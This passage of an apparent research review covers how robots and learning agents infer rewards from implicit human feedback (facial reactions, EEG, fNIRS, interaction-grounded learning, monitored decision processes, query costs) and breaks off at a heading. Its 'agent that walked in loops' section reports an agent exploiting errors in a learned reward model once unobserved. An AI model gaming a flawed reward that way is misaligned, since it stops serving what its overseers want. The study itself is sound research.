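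People also seem to become less facially expressive as they get used to a robot. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) released two sets of recordings with both facial reactions and deliberate ratings. In one, 72 people played six games of Space Invaders beside a small humanoid robot, whose spaceship sometimes crossed over to help them. Players' faces moved more during the spaceship's first visit in the third game than during its third visit in the fourth, although the robot was following the same strategy. In the other, a robot photographer told jokes and gave instructions to 40 people. Their expressiveness rose in the run-up to each photograph but declined slightly over the whole session, and that decline explained little of the variation.

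A decoder trained on people's first few minutes with a robot might therefore misclassify a calmer face later on as a milder opinion. The game recordings are of limited help with this because 83.5% of the players' deliberate feedback was positive, which leaves few examples of players' faces just after they gave negative feedback.

People also reveal what they want through their own work. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people assemble pizzas from ingredients that a robot arm passed to them. If somebody always reaches for the cheese before the vegetables, for example, the robot could infer that it should pass the cheese first. The method, called PIE, describes a person's preferences with one list of weights that applies to both partners' actions. It assumes that

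P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward)

where the reward combines progress on the pizza with the person's preferences, and β describes how consistently the person picks the better action. Between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 0.1 does so only 52% of the time. The same choice is therefore much stronger evidence from a consistent person. PIE combines this evidence with presses of two buttons that rate the robot's actions.

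In 300 simulated collaborations, the average error in the estimated weights was 0.25 with buttons alone, 0.24 with the person's actions alone and 0.15 with both. With 21 real people, the errors were 1.01, 0.91 and 0.85, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The robot would have chosen a wrong action 47% of the time after learning from buttons, 33% after learning from the person's actions and 36% after learning from both. The robot learned afterwards from recorded data, so nobody experienced a robot that had adapted to them. Still, a robot could keep using the weights in the person's absence, and estimating them did not require observing a face.

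### Reactions as an error alarm

Much of the recent work on reactions to robots is narrower than EMPATHIC. It tries to detect that a robot has made a mistake, but not to estimate how bad the mistake was or what the person would have preferred. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023) collected webcam recordings of people reacting to failures as bystanders, who had not chosen to interact with a robot but might have to share a space with one.

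A fixed camera loses the face when the person turns away. *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) put two infrared cameras on a neckband, pointing up at the chin and cheeks, and trained a network to reconstruct the whole expression from those images. Thirty people wore the neckband while watching videos in which robots failed, people failed or nothing went wrong. A detector trained on the reconstructed faces outperformed detectors that used ordinary video or OpenFace, and it generalised especially well to new data from people in its training data. The researchers discarded five people's recordings, two of them at least partly because large earrings had disturbed the images. The neckband can keep recording as its wearer moves around the house, but a robot would still lose the signal when the wearer is somewhere else and can't see what it is doing.

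Most studies of this kind analyse recordings. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a system that runs during the interaction and combines facial action units and speech with the user's feedback and the context of the error. It detected errors faster than a system that waited for the user to report them, and users preferred it.

Shared datasets have also let researchers compare detectors directly. The first in a series of competitions, *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024), supplied recordings of people's faces, speech and body language during robot failures. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) covered errors in conversation, and *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) added the reactions people show before a failure, which EMPATHIC's window largely excluded. Nine teams signed up for each of the last two rounds. Two submitted models in 2025 and three in 2026, and all of them beat the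 organisers' baseline on at least part of the task. A robot could use such a detector to stop and ask what went wrong, but to avoid the same mistake when nobody is there, it would also have to learn which of its actions had triggered the detector.

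## 2020 to 2026: brain signals, and decoders learned without reward labels

A camera picks up little from an observer whose face hardly moves, so some researchers have turned to brain signals. Their decoders still need recordings labelled with the correct reward, as EMPATHIC's did. EMPATHIC obtained its labels by tying participants' pay to the performance of a simulated taxi they watched. Separate theoretical work examines whether an agent could work out what a reaction means without any labels.

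### The brain's response to a mistake

When a person notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's, the brain produces a brief electrical response called an error-related potential. It appears as a small dip in electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. The person doesn't have to press a button or speak.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded this response from five people who silently watched a program play three simple games: steering a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg and getting through a maze. The program moved every 1.5 seconds, and the decoder examined 0.8 seconds of EEG for each move, so there was little doubt which move a response belonged to.

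EEG is noisy, so a single response is hard to pick out. The decoder compares each stretch of signal with the average response to correct moves and the average response to wrong ones, computed from labelled examples. Xu and colleagues report that a decoder trained on one game also worked on another. Without this transfer, the method would be of little use, because researchers can only label responses in games where they already know the right moves.

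In the simplest version, the agent receives a penalty whenever the decoder detects an error, so somebody has to watch every move. In the second version, the observer watches sample games before training begins. The program uses the decoded labels to estimate which moves the observer would choose, and derives an extra reward that replaces the observer during training. This extra reward is a social reward model. To limit the damage from misread brainwaves, the program assumes that the observer chooses better moves more often but not always, much as PIE does. It also reduces the weight on the extra reward from game to game:

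weight = 3 × e^(−game number / 80)

The weight halves about every 55 games, so the agent eventually follows the task reward alone, as DQN-TAMER does. Xu and colleagues report that the brain feedback made training 2.25 times as fast and that their approach needed about 76% fewer labels.

They also argue that reading the brain works better than asking people to press keys. In their test, online workers labelled a program's moves in a maze. At 1.5 seconds per move, the workers correctly labelled 74.1% of the right moves and 53.4% of the wrong ones, even after the researchers removed the quarter who answered less than half the time. At half a second per move, the figures fell to 56.4% and 21.6%. The EEG decoder did better than the workers, but its data came from five people in a laboratory. The workers' scores also seem to count skipped moves as mistakes, so the comparison partly reflects how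 much attention each group paid.

### A simulated arm and twelve recorded brains

That decoder gives a yes or a no. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, use the decoder's uncertainty as well. Their decoder is a small neural network that takes two seconds of EEG and outputs p, the probability that the person has just seen an error. The reward is

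1 − p

A clear error response with p = 0.9 gives a reward of 0.1, and a calm stretch with p = 0.1 gives a reward of 0.9. The program weights this reward and combines it with the task reward.

A simulated robot arm had to pick up a red can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting other objects. Kim and colleagues compared three rewards. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The dense reward added credit for staying close to an ideal path that the researchers had defined. The third added the decoded EEG to the sparse reward. The researchers repeated training five times for each of 12 people's EEG, with 150,000 steps per run.

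| Reward | Success, first third of training | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Dense | 6% | 25% | 54% |
| Sparse plus decoded EEG | 2% | 17% | 39% |

The decoded reward clearly helped an arm that otherwise learned almost nothing. Kim and colleagues call the result comparable to that of the dense reward, which is generous given a gap of 15 percentage points, though success varied so widely that the size of the gap is uncertain. The decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time for most people and barely better than chance for a few. Some arms learned well even with a weak decoder, probably because random decoding mistakes still leave good movements ranked above bad ones. The arm improved slowly with the default EEG weight of 0.1 and did best with 0.7, the highest of the three weights tested.

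However, nobody watched this arm. During training, the program replayed EEG from a public dataset of people watching a different robot. These recordings contain no information about how close this arm is to the cereal box, so for them to be useful, the program must have determined when the arm had made an error and picked a recording to match. Kim and colleagues don't describe how it did this. The recordings therefore added realistic decoding mistakes to the program's own assessment of the arm's behaviour.

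The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that an arm can learn from a reward as noisy as decoded EEG. Kim and colleagues also hoped to capture unspoken preferences, such as wanting the arm to keep well clear of objects, but no one in the experiment expressed one. Kim's (2025) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports the same data and results, so it adds no independent support.

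*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) applied a similar reward to a seven-jointed robot arm reaching past obstacles. The arm learned faster than with a sparse reward, and it also succeeded more often with some weights on the brain signal. The researchers had trained the decoders offline, but that alone doesn't show whether anyone watched the arm as it learned.

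### Blood-oxygen signals

Error-related potentials are usually treated as a yes-or-no signal. Two related papers, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) and *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), look for a graded signal using functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS). fNIRS shines light through the forehead and measures changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Both papers map these measurements to how well an agent is performing and present this as a first step towards a system that trains an agent from such signals.

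*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses fNIRS signals to guide a robot's learning, both as a reward and to decide which stored experiences to prioritize. The robot learns from a small recorded dataset, so nobody reacts live to its new behaviour. If each signal is paired with the action that provoked it, as offline learning normally requires, this is a sounder use of recordings than replaying reactions to a different robot. Credit assignment is harder than with EEG because fNIRS measures blood flow, which responds over several seconds, and an agent may have taken several more actions by then.

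### Learning what a hum means

All these decoders depend on labelled recordings. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) point out that collecting such recordings is laborious, and that brain decoders need recalibrating when the sensors move. They instead let the agent discover what the feedback means by trying actions.

In each round, the agent sees a context x, takes an action a and receives feedback y, which could be a sound, a picture or a list of brain measurements. The feedback reflects a reward r of 0 or 1 that the agent never sees. The rounds are independent, so there are no delayed rewards. The agent learns a policy π together with a reaction decoder ψ, which gives any feedback a score from 0 to 1.

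Suppose the owner of the plant-watering robot sometimes hums and sometimes clicks her tongue, and the robot doesn't know which sound means approval. If it simply looked for the policy and decoder with the highest average score, it could score both sounds as 1 and stop there. Xie and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the score of a baseline policy that is known to be bad:

objective = V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ)

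V(π, ψ) is the average decoded reward when the agent follows π. A decoder that scores everything as 1 now gets 1 − 1 = 0. If the feedback depends only on the hidden reward, the average decoded reward is the decoder's usual score after a success and its usual score after a failure, weighted by how often each occurs. The objective then simplifies to

(V(π) − V(π_bad)) × Δψ

V(π) is the true average reward, and Δψ is the decoder's average score after a success minus its average after a failure. Maximising their product favours a good policy with an accurate decoder. But two negative numbers also have a positive product, so a terrible policy with a reversed decoder can score well too.

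Say the soil is dry on half of all days, and the robot can either water or wait. The owner hums if it makes the right choice and clicks her tongue if it doesn't. The baseline chooses at random, so it is right half the time.

| Policy | Decoder | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | Hum = 1, click = 0 | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 |
| Always wrong | Hum = 0, click = 1 | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 |

The second robot overwaters the wet ferns, doesn't water the dry ones, and interprets the clicking as approval. More data won't help, because the two solutions fit it equally well.

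To break the tie, the designer has to know something that can't be learned from the feedback. If the designer knows that the soil is dry on 80% of days, for example, the baseline can be a robot that never waters, which is right only 20% of the time. The correct solution then scores (1 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.8 and the reversed one scores (0 − 0.2) × (−1) = 0.2. When a perfect policy and decoder are available, the baseline has to be right less than half the time. Random choice meets this condition if there are ten actions and only one is right, but not if there are only two actions. A narrower margin also requires more random trials. In the analysis by Xie and colleagues, halving the margin quadruples the number the agent needs before it can trust the direction of its decoder.

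Their experiment involved no people. The agent saw a handwritten digit and had to name it. The feedback was an unlabelled picture of a one if the answer was right and of a zero if it was wrong. After 60,000 random guesses, the agent named 82.2% of new digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for a similar agent that saw the reward itself.

A program could solve that task without interaction-grounded learning, by sorting the feedback pictures into two piles and treating the smaller one as success. Xie and colleagues prove that sorting fails in general. Suppose success produces a picture of a seven and failure a picture of any other digit. Under random guessing, all ten digits appear equally often, so the agent can't tell from the pictures alone that a seven means success. It can tell from how the feedback changes with its actions, because a good policy can make sevens appear every time and no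 policy can do that for another digit.

### When the reaction also depends on the action

The simplified objective assumes that once the hidden reward is fixed, the feedback does not depend on the context or the action. This strict assumption is called conditional independence. For example, the owner must hum the same way whether the robot correctly watered or correctly waited. Fading praise violates the assumption. Brain signals do too, because the brain responds to seeing the action as well as to judging it.

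Some assumption about what the feedback depends on is unavoidable. If the feedback only repeated the context and the action, the agent would learn nothing new from it and couldn't tell whether watering dry ferns is right or wrong. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) therefore allows the feedback to depend on the action, but still not on the context.

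An example adapted from their paper shows how the original objective fails here. The agent sees a number from 1 to 10 and has to name it. The feedback is the agent's guess if the guess is wrong, and the guess plus one if it is right, with 10 wrapping round to 1. An agent that always guesses 1 gets the feedback "1" nine times out of ten, compared with one time in ten for random guessing. If the decoder treats "1" as praise, this useless policy scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on the objective. The correct policy scores 0 with any decoder, because it produces all ten feedback numbers equally often, as random guessing does.

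The 2022 method avoids this by learning a separate decoder for each action. It also learns f(x, a), which predicts the reward from the context and the action. For each action, it chooses f and ψ to maximise

average of (f × ψ) − (average of f) × (average of ψ)

This quantity is the covariance of f and ψ, which is large when they rise and fall together. In effect, the method trains a social reward model and a reaction decoder so that their outputs agree, without reward labels for either.

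The covariance stays the same if both f and ψ are reversed, so the sign problem returns for each action. The designer now has to know whether a baseline policy is right clearly more or clearly less than half the time when it takes each action. If the soil is dry on 80% of days, a robot acting at random is right 80% of the time when it waters and 20% of the time when it waits, which determines both signs. If the soil is dry on half of all days, the robot is right half the time with either action, so the designer can't determine either sign this way.

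Xie and colleagues tested the new method on 271 classification datasets, where the feedback consisted of the agent's answer and whether it was correct. The new method averaged 35.7% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for an agent that saw the true reward. The original method averaged 15.7%, which is worse than giving the same answer every time. On 83 large datasets, the new method averaged 50.1% and the agent that saw the true reward averaged 58.4%, so the new method seems to need a lot of data.

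They also simulated a brain-reading task in which a person imagines a 7, an 8 or a 9 and the agent must guess which. The feedback mixed the brain's response to seeing the guess with its response to whether the guess was right. Accuracy was 89.1% at the lowest noise level and 64.3% at the highest, while the original method stayed at chance. Software generated the brain signals from real scans, so the experiment had neither a live observer nor replayed reactions to the agent.

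### When people react differently

A click of the tongue may mean disapproval from one person and approval from another. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem for recommender systems, whose users show satisfaction in different ways, and tested their approach in simulations and on records from a real service. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gave the first proof that an efficient algorithm can learn in this personalized setting. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2024) keeps the original, stricter assumption and trains the decoder to enforce it.

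*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the personalised version to tasks with several steps, where the reward and the feedback come only at the end. The method needs no bad baseline, but right answers must be rare. The agent picks its final action at random, and a program tries to infer that action from the feedback. If one action in five is right, feedback that means success identifies the action with certainty, while feedback that means failure leaves four possibilities at 25% each. The feedback that better identifies the action must therefore mean success. With two actions, both kinds of feedback identify the action equally well, so the method can't tell them apart.

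The expected rewards of the K final actions must sum to at most M, where M is less than K/2, and the best action must have an expected reward of at least θ, where θ × (K − M) / M is greater than 1. There may also be dead ends where every action earns the same reward. The designer has to supply that reward in advance, because identical reactions to every action could mean that the user is always pleased or always annoyed.

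In a three-step simulation, 70% of the users gave straightforward feedback and 30% gave exactly the opposite. The agent's average reward approached 0.70, close to the best possible 0.729, so it had learned to interpret feedback from both groups. In a second test, on about 3,700 restaurant and cinema bookings, it reached 0.95 out of 1. Zhang and colleagues built this test from existing dialogues and wrong options written by a language model, so no users took part live.

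Their method lets the feedback depend on the user and the final situation, but not on which final action earned the reward. The 2022 method lets the feedback depend on the final action, but not on the user or the situation. A household robot would probably need a method that allows both kinds of dependence, since its owner has her own habits and may also react differently to watering than to waiting.

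Absence also affects the two methods by Xie and colleagues differently. If the owner goes out on every dry day, the original method compares two policies that receive silence equally often on those days, so the silence cancels out in the subtraction and the robot learns nothing about dry days. The 2022 method relies on feedback that varies with the context, and silence now varies perfectly with the weather. Its decoder could therefore learn to detect whether she is at home instead of whether she approves.

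## What an agent can do after the observer leaves

*Value Internalization* (2024), by Frieda Rong and Max Kleiman-Weiner, studies an agent that can detect whether its observer, called the caregiver, is present. The caregiver rewards the agent for a while and then leaves for good, and the agent keeps learning from a model of her rewards. Broekens tried a similar handover in 2007, but in the newer study the caregiver's reward is the only reason to reach the goal, and the researchers ran the same training with and without the model.

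### A switch for the caregiver's presence

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner add two things to an ordinary decision process. One is the social reward, R_s. The other is a switch, P, which is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent. An agent with a model that predicts a reward R_i then has the utility

U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

where R_e is the task reward. The prediction counts only while she is away. An agent without a model has no last term, so in her absence it has only the task reward to go on.

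The agent moves around a five-by-five grid with three blocks and one green square, all placed at random. It can turn on the spot or move forward, and an episode lasts 20 steps. Each move forward gives a reward of −0.045, which is the only task reward in the experiment. When the agent reaches the green square, the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 and the program generates a new grid.

Suppose the green square is four forward steps away. While the caregiver is present, the trip earns a total reward of 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. After she leaves, it earns −0.18, and turning on the spot carries no penalty, so the best policy is to stay put. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent had learned to reach the green square over 6,000 episodes, but its performance dropped to zero soon after the caregiver left. The fern-watering robot in the earlier example lost its habit because it recorded rewards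 of zero, while this agent was also penalized for every attempt.

### Training the internal model

The internal social reward model is a neural network with the same design as the agent's policy network. The training program fits it to the caregiver's stored rewards by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and those rewards.

Most steps earn no reward, so a model can achieve a low error by always predicting 0. If one step in twenty earns 0.4, its average squared error is only 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.008. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore balanced each training batch between large and small rewards. In a batch where half the examples earn 0.4, always predicting 0 gives an error of 0.08, so learning where the rewards are can reduce the error far more.

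Balancing the batches can inflate the predicted rewards, which the paper doesn't discuss. If the network can't yet tell twenty moves apart and only one of them earns a reward, of 0.4, the true average is 0.02, but the balanced batches pull the prediction towards 0.2. That is more than four times the penalty for a step. With enough data, the network learns to distinguish the moves and the excess disappears. Test error fell about tenfold with each doubling of the number of stored rewards.

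### Carrying on, and learning something new

After its caregiver left, the agent with the model kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed, with no measurable loss when averaged over ten runs.

A harder test measured whether the agent could use the model to learn something the caregiver hadn't taught it. The agent trained with her for 6,000 episodes on grids with a single block, then learned from the model alone for another 6,000 on grids with five. The researchers compared it with a "frozen" agent, which stopped learning when she left, and an "oracle", which kept receiving her true rewards on the new grids. They scored each agent by the reward she would have given. The agent with the model did significantly better than the frozen one (p < 0.05) and not significantly worse than the oracle (p = 0.32), though ten runs are too few to show that it did as well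 as the oracle. On a handful of grids that the researchers designed themselves, the agent with the model did better than the frozen one on all but one, a four-room layout where every agent was already doing about as well as it could.

They attribute this to a reward being easier to predict than a plan. The policy has to find a way around all the blocks, whereas the model only has to recognise a move that lands on the green square, and that move looks much the same however many blocks are elsewhere on the grid. This is a good reason to prefer a reward model to a frozen policy. It also makes the test easy, because the caregiver still wanted the same thing, its object was still green, and nothing on the new grids corresponds to a cactus.

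In the last experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping a second player. Seven blocks turned the grid into a small branching maze, and a boulder at a junction cut the second player off from the green square. The agent could carry the boulder out of the way, but it received the social reward only when the second player reached the square. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the agent without a model stopped helping, while the agent with one kept clearing the path on new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the warm glow that people feel when they are kind, but that is a strong interpretation of a network that predicts a social reward of 0.4 for a certain arrangement of pieces.

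They are more careful about how the caregiver gave reward. A person would more naturally praise the agent as soon as it had moved the boulder out of the way, since the agent's part is then done. An agent that took this praise literally would learn that moving boulders is the goal, and after the caregiver left it might move them whether or not anyone needed to get past. The result therefore depends on a caregiver who rewards only outcomes, not useful steps towards them, which Sophie's teachers did not do.

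### The agent that walked in loops

The researchers then trained the model on a twelfth of the data. If the tenfold rule held over that whole range, the squared error would have been nearly 4,000 times as large. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal reward rose steadily and the number of green squares it reached fell. It had learned to walk in loops that never touched the green square, because the model's predictions along the way were inconsistent and added up to a net gain in reward.

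A small error in the learned reward can make going in circles score higher than reaching goals. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a reward of 0.06 for every step of a loop around four squares. Over 20 steps the loop earns 1.2, more than the 0.8 that the caregiver would have given for two real goals. The loop still scores higher after subtracting the movement penalty of 0.045 per forward step. Half of its steps are turns, which carry no penalty, so it loses 10 × 0.045 = 0.45 and nets 0.75. Two goals at four forward steps each net 0.44, and a third would raise the total only to 0.66.

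This fault would barely change the average test error. The squared error on each of those steps is 0.0036, so if they make up one test example in a hundred, they add 0.000036 to the average. But the agent spends all its time in situations where the model predicts the most reward, however rare they are in the test set. The balanced batches may have made the fault worse, because they push an undertrained model towards predicting too much reward.

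After the caregiver left, the goals fell below the level the agent had reached, so freezing the policy would have been better than learning from this model. Whether to freeze or keep learning therefore depends on how good the model is, which the agent cannot independently check once the caregiver has gone.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose a rule for when a learner is ready to be left. If B(n) is the benefit of a model trained on n social rewards and C(n) is the cost of providing them, the caregiver should leave when

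∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

that is, when one more reward would cost more than it is worth. They concede that a learner can only weakly estimate the benefit, because it depends on an uncertain future, and suggest that cultural evolution might settle the average instead. The rule also presumes that each further lesson is worth less than the one before. The looping agent suggests that the early lessons may be worth very little until the model is accurate enough to optimise, in which case a caregiver who followed the rule from the first day might leave at once.

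### Is the reward gone, or only hidden?

In this formalism, the social reward stops existing when the caregiver leaves. An agent that then turns on the spot is maximising its utility correctly, and the internal model changes what it maximises. The monitored decision processes of Parisi and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the reward still exists but the agent can't see it.

The monitor determines whether the agent sees a reward. It has its own states, such as "the owner is home", and may have actions, such as asking her to look. It also has its own reward, which can penalise being watched. The agent aims to maximise the discounted sum of the environment's and the monitor's rewards, including environment rewards it never sees.

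Parisi and colleagues argue that treating the owner's reaction as delayed doesn't remove the need for the monitor, because she may never react. She may come home, find the wet floor and frown, but the water may also have dried by then, or the robot may have spilled it only where she doesn't look. In those cases she never frowns, even though she would have minded the spill.

Whether an agent can learn the best policy depends on which rewards it could ever observe. Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they differ only where the agent can never see the reward. The problem is solvable if some policy is optimal under every reward function that the agent can't distinguish from the true one, and unsolvable otherwise. In the extreme case, which Parisi and colleagues call hopeless, every policy is optimal under at least one of these reward functions. This happens, for example, when nobody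 ever watches.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's half-watched room is unsolvable by this definition, because nothing the robot sees on the left can prove that the plants on the right should be watered. The robot watered them anyway and was right. The five-block grids of *Value Internalization* also seem unsolvable, since the caregiver never rewarded anything there. In both cases the agent succeeded by assuming that unseen situations resemble seen ones, but the robot made the same assumption about the cacti and was wrong.

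### Gathering rewards before she goes

A reward model can only be as good as the rewards the agent saw while somebody was watching. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses the example of a corridor to show why collecting those rewards can be difficult. A small coin lies at the left end, close to the agent, and a large one lies at the right end. The agent sees a coin's value only after pushing a button, and pushing it carries a penalty.

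Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning they assume an untried action is excellent until experience proves otherwise. Usually, a disappointing reward lowers the agent's estimate, and the agent tries something else. In the corridor, the agent doesn't see the reward when it takes the small coin, so its estimate stays high. Since the small coin is also closer than the large one, pushing the button looks like a waste, and the agent collects the small coin forever.

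The remedy is to choose what to explore without using estimated rewards. The program counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. N is the count for the least-tried state-action pair, and t is the number of steps so far. Whenever (log t) / N exceeds a threshold, the agent heads for that pair by the quickest route it knows. Otherwise, it does what currently looks best. Because the logarithm grows slowly, the agent spends a shrinking share of its time exploring. With a threshold of 1, trying each pair fourteen times is enough for the first million steps. The researchers proved that the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as that of the earlier agent, which used a table of average rewards.

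They tested it on several small grids with five kinds of monitor. One monitor was a panel of experts, only one of whom, chosen at random, was available at any moment. They ran each method 100 times on every combination of grid and monitor, and only theirs found the optimal policy in the great majority of runs on all of them. The other methods also filled in missing rewards from a learned model, but they had not observed enough rewards to train it.

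This guarantee holds only if a household robot tries everything, including dropping the vase. In their original paper, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead try new actions when it knows the owner is home to react, and act cautiously when she is out.

### Assuming the worst

Some rewards stay hidden however much the agent explores, because the owner never goes into the back room or is never free in the evening. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), by Kazemipour and colleagues, sets a standard for such cases. It considers all the reward functions that the agent can't distinguish from the true one, and selects the one that gives every reward the agent can never see its lowest possible value. The best policy under that reward function is called minimax-optimal. In the paper's illustration, one path leads to a snake, one to gold bars and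 one to an outcome the agent can never observe, which may be a snake or a treasure chest. The minimax-optimal agent takes the gold, even if the hidden outcome is the treasure chest.

To encourage exploration, the program gives each uncertain quantity a bonus that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If it has never seen the reward for an action, it drops the bonus on that reward and assumes the reward is as low as possible. That assumption alone would keep it from ever learning the actual reward, so in some episodes it ignores the task and earns a made-up reward for observing rewards it hasn't yet seen. The number of these episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

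The result is the first guarantee for monitored decision processes that applies after a finite time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy is within ε of minimax-optimal on all but about

(states × actions × H) / (ε³ × (1 − γ)⁵ × ρ)

steps, leaving out logarithmic factors. H is the longest episode, and ρ is the lowest chance of seeing a reward that can be seen at all. If the owner notices one action in twenty, the bound is twenty times as large as if she notices every one. With γ = 0.99, the factor (1 − γ)⁵ alone multiplies the number by ten billion, so the formula says how the difficulty grows and is useless for predicting how long a robot would need. The researchers tuned the program's settings by hand for each experiment.

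In one of these experiments, the goal lay beyond squares that gave a reward of −10, and the agent could never see that reward. The program learned to go around them, even when the monitor revealed other rewards only 5% of the time. The method from *Beyond Optimism* kept walking onto them because nothing corrected its random initial guess about their value. Kazemipour and colleagues note that a pessimistic initial guess would have fixed this. Their program did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the rest. With 5% visibility, it needed about 30% fewer steps when it was told in advance how the monitor worked, which suggests that a robot would benefit from knowing its owner's schedule.

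That experiment favored pessimism because the hidden squares really were bad. In the half-watched room, pessimism would harm the plants. If −1 is the lowest reward, a minimax-optimal robot would count every step on the unwatched side as −1, including standing still, so it would stay out and let the ferns there die. The rule protects the owner from anything she hasn't had the chance to judge, but it also gives up whatever she would have liked but never saw.

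### Caution where the models disagree

Mohammedalamen and Bowling's cautious robot compromises between trusting one reward model and assuming the worst. Nearly all of its 500 reward models predict a good reward for watering familiar plants, so it still waters them on the unwatched side.

The robot received plants and cacti as patterns of three digits, 110 for an ordinary plant and 011 for a cactus. The unfamiliar plant that most attracted the ordinary robot was 100, which is the cactus pattern with every digit flipped, and the researchers suggest that the network treated it as a sort of super-plant. The ordinary robot watered it about four times per episode on average, though the data are compatible with any average from one to eight. A moderately cautious policy, which relied on the worst five models in each sample of ten, reduced this watering almost as much as a policy that relied on the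 single worst.

In this test, however, the robot had encountered cacti on the watched side and learned that watering can be bad. It had no such experience in the earlier experiment, where it watered cacti. If every model has been trained only on plants that need water, they may all predict that watering a cactus is good, and then using the most pessimistic prediction doesn't help. Disagreement between models measures how much room the data leave for networks of this kind to give different answers, which isn't quite the same as how likely the owner is to object.

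### Asking, and paying for the answer

The robot could also send her a message. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that sees a reward only if it incurs a fixed query cost. The agent aims to maximise total reward, including the rewards it doesn't see, minus total query cost.

Suppose the robot finds a new plant that is equally likely to benefit from water or be harmed by it. Each watering gives a reward of +1 or −1, and each message to the observer subtracts 0.2. In this framework the robot can ask only about what it is doing now, so it has to water the plant to find out. The first watering is worth 0 on average, minus 0.2 for the message. Half the time the answer is good, and each later watering is then worth 1. With n waterings to go, asking is worth 0.5 × (n − 1) − 0.2, which is positive if there are at least two. If a harmful watering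 gives −10 instead of −1, asking is worthwhile only with eleven or more to go. A robot that could ask before watering would risk only the 0.2. Krueger and colleagues leave delayed answers and questions about past or hypothetical actions to future work.

For the simplest version, a repeated choice between a few options with fixed average rewards, they conclude that the best strategy is to ask for a while at the start and then never again. If the agent doesn't ask now, it will know no more at the next step and have less time left to use an answer. This strategy suits an owner who is around for the first few weeks and then leaves, but the argument assumes her rewards stay the same, so it doesn't apply if she changes her mind about the fern.

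The problem is harder when the agent loses some reward each time it checks what an option earned. Regret is the reward lost compared with choosing the best option every time. Over n rounds, the worst-case regret of a good method grows like n^(1/2) when checking takes away no reward and like n^(2/3) when it does. For a million rounds, that is roughly 1,000 against 10,000, ignoring constants. When two options are nearly equal, an ordinary agent loses almost nothing while it works out which is better, but an agent that loses reward by checking loses the full amount on every check, however close the options are.

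No simple rule says when to stop. One more answer rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that values answers one at a time gives up too early. Krueger and colleagues estimate how many answers in a row it would take for the runner-up to catch up with the favourite, and keep asking while

query cost × number of answers < α × expected loss from settling now

where α is a setting close at hand for the designer to adjust. If a message costs 2 and the runner-up would need five answers, an agent with α = 1 asks only if it expects to lose more than 10 by settling. In simulations this rule was never quite the best, but it held up at both a moderate and a high query cost, while some of its rivals ignored the price and sometimes did badly.

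In a task with several steps, the robot should also consider whether an answer could change what it does. If every route to the ferns goes through the hall, it shouldn't ask for the owner's opinion of the hall. Agents that estimated the value of each answer separately did well on a test corridor with many such unavoidable squares. In a corridor with a reward only at the far end, they asked too much, and when the penalty for asking was high, agents that never asked did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues describe these experiments as limited. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to Bayes-adaptive decision processes, in which the agent's beliefs are part of its state. Asking a question then moves the agent to a better-informed state, and the agent can plan for it like any other move.

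An agent may also fail to stop calling the observer back. In another of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's experiments, the plant-watering robot could ask to see its reward at each step, for a penalty of 0.2. The version that counted unseen rewards as zero kept asking at every step, because by its count a watched watering earned 0.8 and an unwatched one earned nothing. The version that skipped updates without a reward asked every time it watered. Only the robot with a reward model learned to stop asking. Asking also requires someone to be available to answer. Krueger and colleagues point out that keeping a person on call is itself costly, and suggest that the person could set the penalty for a question according to the situation, so that it is higher at three in the morning than at lunch.

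### Do people do the same?

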